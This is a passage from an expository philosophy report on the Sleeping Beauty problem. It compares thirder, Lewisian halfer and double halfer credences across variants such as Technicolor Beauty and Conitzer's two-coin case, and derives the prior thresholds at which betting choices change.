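Long-run proportions also count against 2/3. For the credence on waking, thirders cite the proportion of awakenings and halfers the proportion of runs. Once Beauty knows that it is Monday, the two proportions are the same, because every run has exactly one Monday awakening. In 1,000 runs with a fair coin, Beauty is told 1,000 times that it is Monday, and the coin landed Heads in about 500 of those cases. Yamada, in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, uses this to argue that even odds are fair for a bet offered after the announcement, whatever one thinks about the credence on waking. A Lewisian halfer demands better than even odds to bet on Tails, and a bookmaker who also bets with them on Sunday can use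 this to make a sure profit.

Friederich (2016) objects in *Choosing Beauty* that Lewis's answer can give people credences that would make sense only if they had bizarre causal powers. He supports this objection with a new version of the problem and proposes a general test, that a theory of self-locating belief shouldn't recommend such credences.

A simple case (own example) shows how such credences can arise. On Monday, after Beauty learns the day and before the toss, she sets a dial to the number of extra awakenings she will have if the coin lands Tails. She has known since Sunday which setting she will choose. If the setting is n, there are n + 1 awakenings after Tails, and a Lewisian halfer's credence in Heads on hearing "Monday" is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This credence is 1/2 for n = 0, 2/3 for n = 1 and 999/1000 for n = 998. A Beauty who hopes for Heads would be almost certain of it if she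 planned to choose a very high setting, even though the dial isn't connected to the coin.

A Lewisian halfer can reply that the setting is a sign of Heads without being a cause of it. But when a sign isn't a cause, there is normally some other explanation for the link. In Lewis's story about Bruce the cat, stroking was a sign of purring because the owner's mood led to both. Nothing like that could link Beauty's plans for the dial to a fair coin toss, and over many runs the coin would land Heads half the time at every setting. Lewis's view is arithmetically consistent, but an unexplained link is a lot to accept in order to keep a credence of 1/2 in Heads on waking.

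### An early toss and a late toss

Elga moved the toss to Monday night to make his Monday premise more convincing. This also changes the natural way to draw the problem.

If the researchers toss the coin on Sunday night, it has already landed when Beauty wakes. Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday then differ in a fact about the past, and learning "It is Monday" rules out neither. After learning this, she gives them credences of h and 1 − h if she is a thirder or a double halfer.

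If the experimenters toss the coin on Monday night, the Heads and Tails histories are the same until then, so Monday can be drawn as a single state followed by a chance event. With probability h the coin lands Heads and Beauty sleeps through Tuesday, and with probability 1 − h it lands Tails and she wakes again. When she learns that it is Monday, she knows exactly which state she is in, and the prior h remains as the chance that the coin will land Heads.

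For thirders, the late-toss model gives the same credences as the early-toss model (own calculation). Monday occurs once in every run, so its expected count is 1, and Tuesday's is 1 − h. Thirders' credence that it is Monday is therefore 1/(2 − h). Multiplying this by the chance h of Heads gives a credence in Heads of h/(2 − h), as before.

Halfers have more trouble. Their credence that it is Monday is h + (1 − h)/2 = (1 + h)/2. Multiplying this by the chance of Heads gives h(1 + h)/2, which for a fair coin is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, rather than the 1/2 they assign to Heads on waking. This is the same mismatch that appeared earlier for double halfers. It arises because a halfer can't consistently use the chance of Heads as their credence in Heads given that it is Monday, treat Tuesday as possible, and have credence 1/2 in Heads on waking.

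Lewisian halfers can avoid this by insisting on two Monday states even before the toss. Lewis's framework allows it because a possible world in his sense includes the whole future, so Beauty's Monday is either in a world where the coin will land Heads or in one where it will land Tails. With two Monday states, these halfers would pay up to 67 cents for a dollar on Heads. If they used the single-state model in the causal formula of Cooper and colleagues, Monday would have weight 1, the expected payoff would be calculated with the chance h, and they would pay up to 50 cents. So a Lewisian halfer can't treat the choice between the two models as a matter of convenience.

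Elga's timing premise rules out a compromise in which a halfer accepts 2/3 if the coin has already landed and 1/2 if it hasn't. The compromise would respect the chance of a future toss, but it would make the credence depend on when the coin is tossed. Yamada, who defends double halfing, also calls the timing inessential.

### Does waking tell Beauty anything?

Lewis started from the premise that waking is irrelevant to how the coin landed. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) attacks this premise with a case in which Beauty has a lucid dream on both mornings, before any awakening and however the coin lands. She reasons perfectly well while dreaming, but she doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday, because if it is Tuesday, the drug has erased her memory of Monday.

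By Lewis's reasoning, she has no evidence in the dream that bears on the coin, so her credence in Heads is still 1/2. Some of that 1/2 must go to "Heads, and today is Tuesday", which the dream doesn't exclude. When the researchers wake her, she rules this possibility out, because they would never wake her on a Tuesday after Heads. If x was her credence in "Heads, and today is Monday" while dreaming, her credence in Heads after conditionalising is x/(x + 1/2), which is below 1/2 because x is below 1/2. Ackermans concludes that Lewisian halfing in its original form is inconsistent.

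Getting from "below 1/2" to 1/3 also requires assuming that, in the dream, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely and the day is independent of the coin. If the prior credence in Heads is h, "Heads and Monday" then has credence h/2, and waking lowers the credence in Heads from h to (h/2)/(h/2 + 1 − h) = h/(2 − h) (own calculation for general h). Piccione and Rubinstein obtained the same numbers from four equally likely combinations of coin and day. In the dream, Beauty actually has credences in all four.

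One could resist this by denying that Beauty may conditionalise on waking. Darren Bradley has suggested that conditionalisation is required only when the things one might learn cover every possibility. Beauty can learn by waking that it isn't Tuesday-after-Heads, but she can never learn that it is, because she would be asleep.

Ackermans answers with another example. You have lost track of the date in June and think all thirty days equally likely. Someone tosses a coin out of your sight. If it landed Heads and today is not 1 June, you will die in five seconds. You survive. You could never have learned that you had died, but survival still seems strong evidence for Tails. Conditionalising on it lowers your credence in Heads from 1/2 to 1/31 (own calculation). A rule that kept Heads at 1/2 would have to move all your credence in Heads on the other 29 days onto "Heads, and today is 1 June".

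A Lewisian halfer can also say that a Beauty who dreams is in a different experiment. Ackermans replies that the original description doesn't exclude dreams. That may be true, but it doesn't settle whether a Beauty who has no credences before she wakes should end up with the same credences as one who dreams.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, defends 1/2 on other grounds. He asks which way of revising her beliefs Beauty should prefer on Sunday, given how accurate she can expect the resulting beliefs to be. If the coin lands Tails, she will have the same credences on Tuesday as on Monday, because the drug resets her. If only Monday's accuracy mattered, she would do best to have credence 1/2 in Heads and be certain that it is Monday. Schwarz calls this position *steadfast halfing* and rejects it because, after Tails, she would still be certain on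 Tuesday that it is Monday. He argues that both awakenings should count equally.

The best credences depend on whether one averages accuracy over the awakenings in each history or adds it up (own calculation). Averaging gives Heads-Monday a weight of 1/2 and each Tails state a weight of 1/4. On the usual measures of accuracy, the best credences equal the weights, so averaging yields the halfer's credences. Adding gives each state a weight of 1/2, and these weights rescale to the thirder's 1/3. Ackermans describes Schwarz's standard as the average and objects that it has very counterintuitive consequences in other cases.

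Schwarz agrees that Beauty's evidence on Monday morning supports 1/3. He thinks the best way for a forgetful person to revise beliefs can lead to credences other than those the evidence at the time supports, and that this may explain some of the long disagreement. So his defence of 1/2 doesn't support Lewis's claim about the evidence.

### How double halfers stay at 1/2

Double halfers agree with Lewis that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and with Elga that it should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. They can give a simple reason for both. Beauty already knew that she would wake on Monday, so she learns only her position in time, and one might think that such news should never change a credence about the world. Titelbaum calls this principle the *Relevance-Limiting Thesis*. Lewis can't accept it, because his Beauty raises her credence in heads from 1/2 to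 2/3 on this kind of news.

The earlier arithmetic suggests that Nick Bostrom's "hybrid" model violates conditionalisation, but in *Sleeping beauty and self-location* he says that it only appears to. As Titelbaum reports the argument, Beauty learns both that today is Monday and that somebody has told her so today. Her credence in Heads should match her earlier credence in Heads conditional on both facts, and there is no reason to expect that to be higher than 1/2. Titelbaum replies that Beauty was already certain she would hear the day at some point during each awakening. From the extra fact she learns only that the moment of the announcement has passed, and in his theory adding it makes no difference to her credence in Heads.

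Pust argues, more radically, that nobody can conditionalise on a newly acquired belief about the present. On this view, "It is Monday" thought at five past twelve is a different proposition from "It is Monday" thought at noon, and Beauty had no credence in the later one at noon because she couldn't yet think it. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, answers that "today" refers to a whole day, so "Today is Monday" is the same proposition at both times and Beauty can conditionalise on it as on anything else. The usual counterexamples to conditionalising on such beliefs involve an answer that changes, as when a clock that read 12:00 comes to read 12:05, but Beauty knows that the day doesn't change between her waking and hearing what day it is. Ackermans's account of her case seems the better one, and on that account double halfers need some other reason to treat the announcement differently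 from ordinary evidence.

Titelbaum also devised a case in which double halfers are open to their own objection to Lewis, that his view gives Beauty a credence above 1/2 in Heads on a future toss of a fair coin. The researchers toss a fair coin on Monday, as usual, and another on Tuesday that affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that *today's* coin will land Heads? A halfer gives 1/2 to "It is Monday and Monday's coin lands Heads" and 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 to "It is Tuesday and Tuesday's coin lands Heads", for a total of 5/8. A thirder gets 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

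Pust defends the 5/8 by pointing out that Beauty knows other chances too. The chance is 1/2 that she is awake for just one toss and it lands Heads, 1/4 that she is awake for one Heads and one Tails, and 1/4 that she is awake for no Heads. These chances give her 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. When two known chances conflict, one should normally use the one with the more specific description, but "a toss of a fair coin" and "a run of this experiment" describe different things, so neither is more specific than the other. Pust concludes that the chances do not establish either 1/2 or 5/8. Even if he is right, this only removes an objection to 5/8 without giving a reason to accept it.

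### Technicolor Beauty

In Technicolor Beauty, Titelbaum's best-known variant, Beauty gets evidence that has nothing to do with the coin. A friend on the research team secretly rolls a fair die. If the number is odd, he leaves red paper where she will see it on Monday and blue paper on Tuesday. If it is even, he swaps the colors. Beauty knows the arrangement but not the number.

| Coin and die | Prior probability | Monday | Tuesday |
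|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, odd | h/2 | red | asleep |
| Heads, even | h/2 | blue | asleep |
| Tails, odd | (1 − h)/2 | red | blue |
| Tails, even | (1 − h)/2 | blue | red |

Suppose she wakes and sees red. If the coin landed Heads, the number must be odd, because with an even number the only sheet she sees is blue. If it landed Tails, she sees red at some point whether the number is odd or even. So seeing red rules out one of the four histories, "Heads, even".

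After a red sheet, a double halfer keeps the three states other than "Heads, even" and rescales their credences. Heads then has credence (h/2)/(h/2 + 1 − h) = h/(2 − h), so for a fair coin it drops from 1/2 to 1/3. A blue sheet has the same effect, with odd and even exchanged. If the researchers reveal after a red sheet that it is Monday, only "Heads, odd" and "Tails, odd" remain, and the credence in Heads returns to 1/2 (own calculation).

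Titelbaum answers the natural objection that the coloured paper makes this a different problem by asking what Beauty should think between waking and noticing the paper. She is then in the same position as the original Beauty, except that she knows she will soon see red or blue. Her credence in Heads should be 1/3 whichever colour she sees, so it should be 1/3 already. *A challenge for halfers* makes the same point about a Beauty who hasn't opened her eyes. If she knows that anything she sees will justify a lower credence in Heads, it seems absurd to wait until she looks before lowering it.

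Lewisian halfers don't have the same problem (own calculation). Before looking, they have credence h in Heads, half of it on a red sheet, and (1 − h)/4 in each of the four Tails states, two of which have a red sheet. Seeing red leaves h/2 for Heads and (1 − h)/2 for Tails, so after renormalizing, their credence in Heads is still h. Titelbaum thinks the case refutes Lewis too, because in Titelbaum's theory Beauty should start from her Sunday credences and learn that she wakes on the red-paper day. A Lewisian halfer will reply that this ignores how she came to see red, since after Tails she had only an even chance of seeing it at this awakening.

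The result is most awkward for double halfers because real awakenings are full of such details. Suppose each awakening independently has one of k equally likely features, such as the pattern of noises outside the window. For a double halfer, the prior probability that a particular feature occurs at least once is 1/k after Heads and 2/k − 1/k² after Tails. With a fair coin, their credence in Heads on noticing the feature is therefore k/(3k − 1). This is 1/2 if k = 1 and all awakenings look alike, 2/5 if k = 2, and about 0.345 if k = 10 (own calculation), and it approaches 1/3 as k grows. A double halfer can have credence 1/2 in Heads only if Beauty's two awakenings match in every detail she notices, including ones as small as a cough in the corridor.

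### Two coins

In Conitzer's counterexample, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and again she doesn't remember Monday on Tuesday. The researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday. They show her how one coin landed on Monday and how the other landed on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins apart. When she wakes and sees Heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed the same way?

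Conitzer argues against a principle that Briggs named the *Halfer Rule*. Under this rule, Beauty eliminates the possible worlds that her evidence rules out and rescales her credences in the rest, keeping their ratios. Double halfers use this rule for credences about the world, but it doesn't determine how to divide a world's credence among its states. Seeing Heads eliminates only the world where both coins landed Tails. The other three began with probability 1/4 each, so they now have 1/3 each. The coins match in only one of them, so her credence that they match is 1/3. By symmetry, it would also be 1/3 if she saw Tails.

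This is hard to believe. On Sunday the credence was clearly 1/2, and how one fair coin landed is no evidence about whether the other matches it. Under the Halfer Rule, Beauty's credence that the coins match would return to 1/2 if the researchers then told her that it is Monday, because this would also rule out the world where only Tuesday's coin landed Heads. While her credence was 1/3, she already knew that it would return to 1/2 whichever day they named. Conitzer considers this perhaps the most egregious violation of the Reflection Principle in the debate, because Beauty stays awake and loses no memories between the two credences.

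A thirder does not have this difficulty. In 1,000 runs, Beauty would see Heads twice in each of the 250 runs with two Heads and once in each of the 500 runs with one Heads and one Tails, or about 1,000 times in total. The coins match on half of these occasions (own calculation).

According to Conitzer, halfers can avoid the problem by treating the present awakening as if it were drawn at random from all of Beauty's awakenings in the actual world. Beauty was certain to see Heads at that awakening if both coins landed Heads, and had a 1/2 chance of seeing it if only one did. The credence that the coins match is then (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2, as it should be. Lewisian halfing gives the same answer, because it also splits each history's probability among all of its awakenings before using the evidence.

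But the answer changes if the researchers let Beauty sleep through any day whose coin landed Tails and otherwise do everything as before. Suppose she wakes and sees Heads. Every awakening is now a Heads awakening, so the random choice no longer favours the world with two Heads, and each of the three worlds gets credence 1/3.

| Credence that the coins match, after seeing Heads | Woken on both days | Woken only on Heads days |
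|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halfer, awakening treated as picked at random | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Halfer Rule | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A halfer who adopts this reply must explain why it matters what would have happened on a Tails day. Beauty has just seen Heads, and if she had woken on a Tails day, she would have known the difference at once. If the halfer agrees that it doesn't matter, the first column must match the second, and the credence with two awakenings goes back to 1/3.

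Conitzer mentions another drawback, from a case by the philosopher John Pittard. Two participants who each treat their own awakening as a random choice can end up with different credences, even though they have the same information and can talk freely. Pittard accepts this and argues that rational people can disagree in such a situation. Conitzer points out that a third party could profit by betting with each participant at the odds that participant thinks fair.

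## When the choice depends on the prior over the coin

Beauty's credence in Heads can change a lot without changing what she should do, and sometimes a small change reverses her choice. A game from Conitzer makes it easy to tell which will happen. At every awakening, Beauty presses one of two buttons. If the coin landed Heads, Left earns her 3 dollars and Right earns nothing. If it landed Tails, Right earns her 2 dollars and Left earns nothing. As with the tickets, the researchers pay her only after the experiment. They must offer the same two buttons every time because, as Conitzer notes about such games in general, Beauty could otherwise rule out some states from her options.

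Conitzer considers only a fair coin and a Beauty who doesn't know the day. The thresholds below for other coins and other observations are this report's own calculations, using the same payoffs.

### The prior at which Left becomes better

What Beauty earns at any other awakening cancels, as the second ticket did, so she only has to compare what the buttons earn at this one. If her credence in Heads is c, Left is worth 3c and Right is worth 2(1 − c). Left is therefore better if

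3c > 2(1 − c), which means c > 2/5.

At exactly 2/5, both buttons are worth 1.20 dollars and she can press either. Right earns the same in both Tails states, so it doesn't matter how she divides her credence between them.

This cutoff comes from the payoffs and is the same for every causal decision theorist, but thirders and halfers need different priors to reach it. Substituting each rule's credences into c > 2/5 gives the following.

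- A thirder who doesn't know the day has credence h/(2 − h) in Heads. This is above 2/5 if 5h > 4 − 2h, so she presses Left if h > 4/7.
- A halfer of either kind who doesn't know the day has credence h, so she presses Left if h > 2/5.
- After hearing "Monday", a thirder or double halfer has credence h, and the threshold is 2/5.
- After hearing "Monday", a Lewisian halfer has credence 2h/(1 + h). This is above 2/5 if 10h > 2 + 2h, so the threshold is 1/4.
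- After hearing "Tuesday", everyone has credence 0 in Heads and presses Right.

So a thirder has one threshold before she knows the day and a lower one after she learns it is Monday, and the two thresholds divide the possible coins into three groups.

| Prior h | Thirder, day unknown | Thirder, "Monday" | Thirder, "Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/5 | Right | Right | Right |
| Between 2/5 and 4/7 | Right | Left | Right |
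| Above 4/7 | Left | Left | Right |

A fair coin belongs to the middle group. Before a thirder knows the day, Left is worth 1/3 × $3 = $1 and Right is worth 2/3 × $2 = $1.33, so she presses Right. If she hears "Monday", Left is worth 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 and Right is worth 1/2 × $2 = $1, so she presses Left. If she hears "Tuesday", Right is worth $2 and Left is worth nothing. Hearing "Monday" changes her choice because half of Right's earlier value came from the possibility that it was Tuesday.

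With a fair coin, halfers of both kinds press Left before they know the day. They still press Left if they learn it is Monday, but switch to Right if they learn it is Tuesday. Thirders differ only in pressing Right before they know the day. With h = 0.3, everyone presses Right on waking. A Lewisian halfer who then learns it is Monday raises her credence in Heads from 0.3 to about 0.46 and switches to Left, while thirders and double halfers stay with Right.

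### A coloured sheet changes the double halfer's choice

Learning that it is Monday never changes a double halfer's choice in this game, because her threshold is 2/5 before and after. But learning something unrelated to the coin can change her choice. In Titelbaum's (2008) Technicolor setup, a die determines whether Beauty's friend puts out red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse.

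Suppose the coin is fair. Before the double halfer looks at the paper, her credence in Heads is 1/2, so Left is worth $1.50 and Right is worth $1. She prefers Left. Seeing either colour lowers her credence to 1/3, which makes Left worth $1 and Right worth $1.33, so she prefers Right. If she then hears "Monday", her credence returns to 1/2 and she prefers Left again. Seeing either colour raises her threshold, the prior probability of Heads above which she prefers Left, from 2/5 to 4/7. Looking at the paper therefore reverses her choice for every prior between those values. It doesn't change the choice of a thirder, whose threshold is 4/7 before and after looking, or of a Lewisian halfer, whose threshold stays at 2/5.

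Thirders also change their minds when they learn something, but they don't know in advance what they will learn. With a fair coin, a thirder on waking has credence 2/3 that it is Monday. If she learns which day it is before she chooses, she expects 2/3 × 1.50 + 1/3 × 2 = 1.67 dollars from this awakening, compared with 1.33 dollars if she doesn't. She would therefore pay up to 33 cents for the information, as one would expect if it is useful to her decision.

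Before she looks, the double halfer knows that she is about to switch to Right. She still values Right at 1 dollar and Left at 1.50, so she would pay up to 50 cents to press a button with her eyes shut. Paying to avoid seeing the colour of a sheet of paper is strange when the colour depends only on a die and the day, and both colours would have the same effect.

Ordinary details such as background noise can have the same effect. If each awakening independently has one of n equally likely noises, a double halfer who has noticed the noise presses Left if h > (4n − 2)/(7n − 2). With n = 1, the threshold is 2/5, as before. With n = 2, it is 1/2. If the coin is fair, she is therefore indifferent when there are two possible noises and presses Right when there are three or more. As n grows, the threshold approaches the thirder's 4/7.

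The colour moves the double halfer to the button that thirders recommend, but other observations can move her away from it. In Conitzer's two-coin case, Beauty wakes on both days and sees one fair coin each time. Suppose Left now pays 3 dollars if the coins match and Right pays 2 if they differ. Under the Halfer Rule, her credence in a match is 1/2 before she looks, 1/3 after she sees either side of a coin, and 1/2 again once she learns the day, so she prefers Left, then Right, then Left again. A thirder's credence is 1/2 throughout, so she always prefers Left.

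### The thirder's threshold in general

The thresholds of 4/7 and 2/5 come from the same formula. Suppose m Heads states and k Tails states match Beauty's present observation. Left pays a > 0 at each of these Heads states, Right pays b > 0 at each of these Tails states, and both pay nothing otherwise.

A thirder's credence is h/D in each Heads state and (1 − h)/D in each Tails state, where D = mh + k(1 − h) makes the credences add up to 1. The two buttons are worth

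- Left: m × (h/D) × a
- Right: k × ((1 − h)/D) × b.

Both values contain the same D, so it cancels, and Left is better if mah > kb(1 − h). Adding kbh to both sides gives (ma + kb)h > kb. The thirder therefore presses Left if

h > kb/(ma + kb).

When Beauty doesn't know the day, m = 1 and k = 2, so with payoffs of 3 and 2 the threshold is 4/(3 + 4) = 4/7. Learning that it is Monday reduces k to 1, which lowers the threshold to 2/(3 + 2) = 2/5. If the researchers woke her four times after Tails, the threshold on waking, before she learned the day, would be 8/11.

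The formula is easier to use as odds. A thirder presses Left if the prior odds of Heads to Tails are higher than kb to ma. On waking, she needs odds above 4 to 3. Learning that it is Monday removes one of the two Tails states, which halves the odds she needs to 2 to 3. A fair coin has odds of 1 to 1, so she presses Left only after learning that it is Monday.

The threshold also applies to ordinary bets. Yamada compares an "Early Bet" on Heads, which Beauty can make whenever she wakes, with a "Late Bet", which she can make only after learning that it is Monday. If a bet wins x dollars on Heads and loses 1 dollar on Tails, accepting it corresponds to Left, with a = x and b = 1. A fair coin is at the threshold if mx = k. This gives x = 2 for the Early Bet and x = 1 for the Late Bet, the same odds Yamada obtains for a thirder who uses causal decision theory. At odds of 1.5 to 1, she would refuse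 the Early Bet and accept the Late Bet.

If chance also affects what Beauty sees, m and k are expected numbers of matching states. In Technicolor Beauty, the expected number of red-paper awakenings is 1/2 after Heads and 1 after Tails. Only the ratio of m to k matters, so the threshold is still 4/7. The count would also have to include anything else with Beauty's present observation that might be her, such as a simulation of her.

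Halfers' thresholds have the same form, with different numbers in place of m and k. A double halfer uses the probability, given each coin outcome, that the observation occurs at least once. A Lewisian halfer uses the expected share of awakenings that have the observation. Each cell in the table gives the number for Heads, the number for Tails and the resulting threshold (own calculation).

| Observation | Thirder: expected number | Double halfer: probability of at least one | Lewisian halfer: expected share |
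|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, nothing more | 1, 2: 4/7 | 1, 1: 2/5 | 1, 1: 2/5 |
| Red paper | 1/2, 1: 4/7 | 1/2, 1: 4/7 | 1/2, 1/2: 2/5 |
| "Monday" | 1, 1: 2/5 | 1, 1: 2/5 | 1, 1/2: 1/4 |
| "Tuesday" | 0, 1: never Left | 0, 1: never Left | 0, 1/2: never Left |

If the observation can occur at most once in each history, the double halfer's probability equals the thirder's expected number. So the double halfer and the thirder agree about the red paper and about Monday, but not upon waking.

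In the thirder's formula, k and b appear only as a product. Waking Beauty twice after Tails therefore has the same effect on her threshold as waking her once and doubling Right's payoff to 4 dollars. Zhang (2026) objects in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* that thirders mistake an outcome's weight for its probability. Zhang's example is a game that pays 1 for Heads and 2 for Tails. Over many rounds, a third of the winnings come from Heads, but nobody would conclude that the probability of Heads is 1/3. We can't use the threshold of 4/7 to decide whether Zhang is right about Beauty, because it would be the same whether her second awakening made Tails more probable or only made it worth more.

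### When the prior drops out

The prior can become irrelevant to Beauty's choice in two main ways. The first is that her observation fits only one outcome of the coin toss. If she observes "Tuesday", no Heads state matches, so m = 0 and the threshold is kb/kb = 1. Even if the coin lands Heads 999 times in 1,000, which makes a Tuesday awakening very rare, she is certain of Tails when she observes "Tuesday" and presses Right. If only Heads states matched her observation, k would be 0 and she would press Left for any h above 0.

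The second is that the same act is best in every state that she can't rule out. Suppose the researchers change the game so that Left pays 3 dollars at every awakening, while Right still pays 2 after Tails and nothing after Heads. Left is now better by 3 dollars in Heads-Monday and by 1 dollar in each Tails state. Beauty should press it for any prior. Her credence in Heads still depends on h, and thirders and halfers still disagree about it, but she doesn't need it to choose. (The threshold formula doesn't apply here, because Right's advantage after Tails is negative.)

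The prior over the coin doesn't affect the choice if the same act has the highest expected payoff given Heads and given Tails, even if that act isn't best in every state. For example, suppose the original payoffs are changed so that on Tuesdays Left pays $3 and Right pays nothing. If Beauty doesn't know the day, she gives the two Tails states equal credence, so given Tails, Left is worth $1.50 and Right is worth $1. Given Heads, Left is worth $3 and Right is worth nothing. She therefore presses Left for every prior, although Right would be better in Tails-Monday.

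Unlike the previous result, this one also requires Beauty's credence that it is Monday, given Tails, to be less than 3/5. Otherwise, Right would be at least as good. Thirders and both kinds of halfer have a credence of 1/2, so they all meet this condition.

Under each of the three rules, the prior h affects how much total credence Beauty gives the Heads states and the Tails states, but not how she divides that credence within each group. An act's value is therefore a weighted average of its value given Heads and its value given Tails, and only the weights depend on h. If one act is best given Heads and also best given Tails, it is best for every h. If no act is best in both cases, the choice must change at some point as h rises from near 0 to near 1, provided that both outcomes are consistent with the observation.

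With more than two acts, the choice can change more than once as the prior for Heads rises. Suppose a third button always pays 1.25 dollars. It is the best choice when Beauty's credence in Heads is between 3/8 and 5/12, because Left and Right are each worth only about 1.20 dollars near the cutoff between them. For a thirder who doesn't know the day, that range corresponds to a prior between 6/11 and 10/17. She presses Right below that range and Left above it.

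### A prior far from the threshold

The prior can matter even when Beauty doesn't need to know it precisely. Suppose the researchers wake her 999 times after Tails and otherwise use the original payoffs. A thirder who doesn't know the day then has a threshold of 1998/2001, or about 0.9985. She presses Right whether the coin is fair or lands Heads 99 times out of 100, so learning that it is somewhat bent would give her no reason to reconsider.

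She would have a reason to press Left if the coin landed Heads 999 times in 1,000, because that is above the threshold. On Tuesday in the original game, no coin with any chance of Tails would make her press Left. Such a heavily biased coin is very rare, so the two cases can look much alike in practice, but the stakes also affect them differently. With 999 Tails awakenings and a fair coin, a thirder switches to Left if it pays more than 1,998 dollars after Heads. On Tuesday, raising Left's payoff after Heads to a million dollars would change nothing, since she knows that the coin didn't land Heads.

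How far the prior is from the threshold also depends on the rule. With the same 999 awakenings, a halfer who doesn't know the day still has a threshold of 2/5. She presses Left if the coin is fair, but would switch if h were 0.39. So a halfer in this game needs fairly accurate information about the coin, while a thirder needs almost none.

### A coin that nobody has tossed yet

If the coin toss is still to come, the prior matters even when Beauty knows exactly which state she is in. Suppose the researchers have just told Beauty that it is Monday, and they will toss the coin tonight. On Wednesday, they will pay her 3 dollars if she presses Left today and the coin lands Heads, or 2 dollars if she presses Right today and it lands Tails.

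If Monday is a single state before the toss, she has credence 1 in that state. Left is still worth 3h and Right is still worth 2(1 − h), so she presses Left if h > 2/5. With a fair coin, she would press Left, which has an expected value of 1.50 dollars.

Cooper and colleagues' formal description of a decision problem shows where the prior enters. It contains an *initial distribution*, which gives the probability of starting in each state, and a *transition function*, which gives the probability of each next state after a given act. If the researchers toss the coin on Sunday, h belongs to the initial distribution and affects Beauty's credences about where she is. If they toss it on Monday night, h belongs to the transition function and affects the probabilities of what follows from her act. Learning which state she is in removes her uncertainty about where she is, but not about what will follow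 from her act. So when one checks whether an observation fits only one coin outcome, any outcome that could still happen has to count as fitting.

For thirders and double halfers, the Monday threshold is 2/5 whether the toss is early or late. Zhang defends a halfer view on which the timing matters. If the toss is late, Beauty knows when she hears that it is Monday that the coin has not been tossed yet. If the toss is early, she has no such information. Following a criticism by Marc Burock, Zhang concludes that with a fair coin, her credence in Heads after hearing that it is Monday should be 1/2 if the toss is late and 2/3 if it is early. Elga's timing premise rules out this compromise.

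Both credences are above 2/5, so with a fair coin Beauty makes the same choice in this game whether the toss is early or late. With a biased coin, her choices can differ. If Zhang's reasoning carries over to other priors, the Monday threshold is 1/4 for an early toss and 2/5 for a late one (own calculation). With h = 0.3, Beauty should then press Left if the coin has already been tossed and Right if it has not.

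That is hard to accept because in 1,000 runs of either version, the coin would land Heads about 300 times, so always pressing Left on Monday would earn about 900 dollars and always pressing Right would earn about 1,400. Zhang agrees that moving the toss doesn't change the probabilities of the experiment's results. Zhang also rejects causal decision theory for Beauty's problem, but this doesn't help here, because each history has only one Monday awakening. An evidential decision theorist who adds up the payoffs at every matching state therefore compares the same two numbers as a causal decision theorist.

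The coin's bias can matter even on Tuesday. Suppose the researchers toss the same coin again on Tuesday evening and use the second toss to determine the payoff of the button Beauty presses that day. She is certain that the first toss landed Tails, whatever the prior was. But she should press Left if h > 2/5, because h is also the chance that the second toss will land Heads.

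## Independent bets: when causal choices add up to the best plan

With a fair coin and no news about the day, halfers who follow causal decision theory press Left in Conitzer's game, and thirders press Right. Pressing Left every time earns 3 dollars after Heads and nothing after Tails, so its ex ante value is 1/2 × 3 = 1.50 dollars. Pressing Right every time earns nothing after Heads and 2 + 2 = 4 dollars after Tails, so its ex ante value is 1/2 × 4 = 2 dollars. The halfer therefore earns, on average, 50 cents less per run than she would by pressing Right.

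Conitzer raises the worry that this is a quirk of one game and that some other game might favour the halfer. He answers it with a proof about a class of games he calls *additive*.

### What makes a game additive

In an additive game, Beauty never has to coordinate her actions across awakenings. Conitzer's definition places two requirements on every history.

- *Her acts don't change the rounds.* The number of awakenings doesn't depend on what she does, and neither does what she observes at each of them.
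- *Her payoffs add up.* Switching from one act to another at one awakening changes the total payoff by the same amount, whatever she does at the other awakenings.

For a history with two awakenings, write π(a, y) for the total payoff if she does a at one and y at the other. The payoffs add up if

π(a, y) − π(b, y) = π(a, z) − π(b, z)

for all acts a and b at the one awakening and y and z at the other, and if the same holds with the two awakenings exchanged. In longer histories, y and z stand for whole lists of acts at all the other awakenings.

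The 60-cent ticket passes this test, because buying it after Tails gains Beauty 40 cents whether or not she buys the other one. The game that pays a dollar when her two answers differ fails it, because switching from "Heads" to "Tails" gains her a dollar if her other answer is "Heads" and loses her a dollar if it is "Tails". The absent-minded driver's problem fails the requirement about rounds, because turning off at the first junction prevents him from reaching the second.

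The payoffs must add up, and Beauty's acts must also not affect what she observes later. Conitzer warns that if they did, an act could be valuable mainly for what it lets her find out later, and these indirect gains might not add up even when the direct ones do.

### Why the thirder's choices add up

According to Conitzer's Proposition 1, a thirder who follows causal decision theory at each awakening gets the highest possible ex ante value in every additive game, while a halfer who does the same sometimes gets less. The proof for thirders has four steps.

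To split the payoff, we choose a default act for each state, such as refusing a ticket. Let g(s, a) be what Beauty gains by doing a at state s instead of the default. We start from a history in which she takes the default everywhere and switch her acts one at a time to what she actually does. Because payoffs add up, each switch changes the total by exactly g(s, a). The payoff of a history is therefore a constant plus the gains at its states.

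*Group the gains by observation.* A policy gives the same act to every state with the same observation. Take all the states with observation o, and write P(Hₛ) for the prior probability of the history that contains s. If Beauty does a whenever she observes o, these states contribute

W(o, a) = Σ P(Hₛ) × g(s, a)

to her ex ante value. What she does on other observations doesn't appear in this sum. The best policy therefore picks, for each observation separately, the act with the highest W.

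The thirder chooses the act a that maximises W(o, a)/D, where D is the expected number of states with observation o. Her credence in each such state s is P(Hₛ)/D. Her earnings at other awakenings add the same amount to the value of every act, so they cancel when she compares acts. The value of a relative to the default is therefore Σ (P(Hₛ)/D) × g(s, a), which equals W(o, a)/D.

D is positive, and the thirder's acts can't change it because they don't change the rounds. Dividing every W by D therefore doesn't change their order, so the act she prefers on observing o is the one the best policy assigns to o. Since this is true of every observation, her separate choices make up the best policy.

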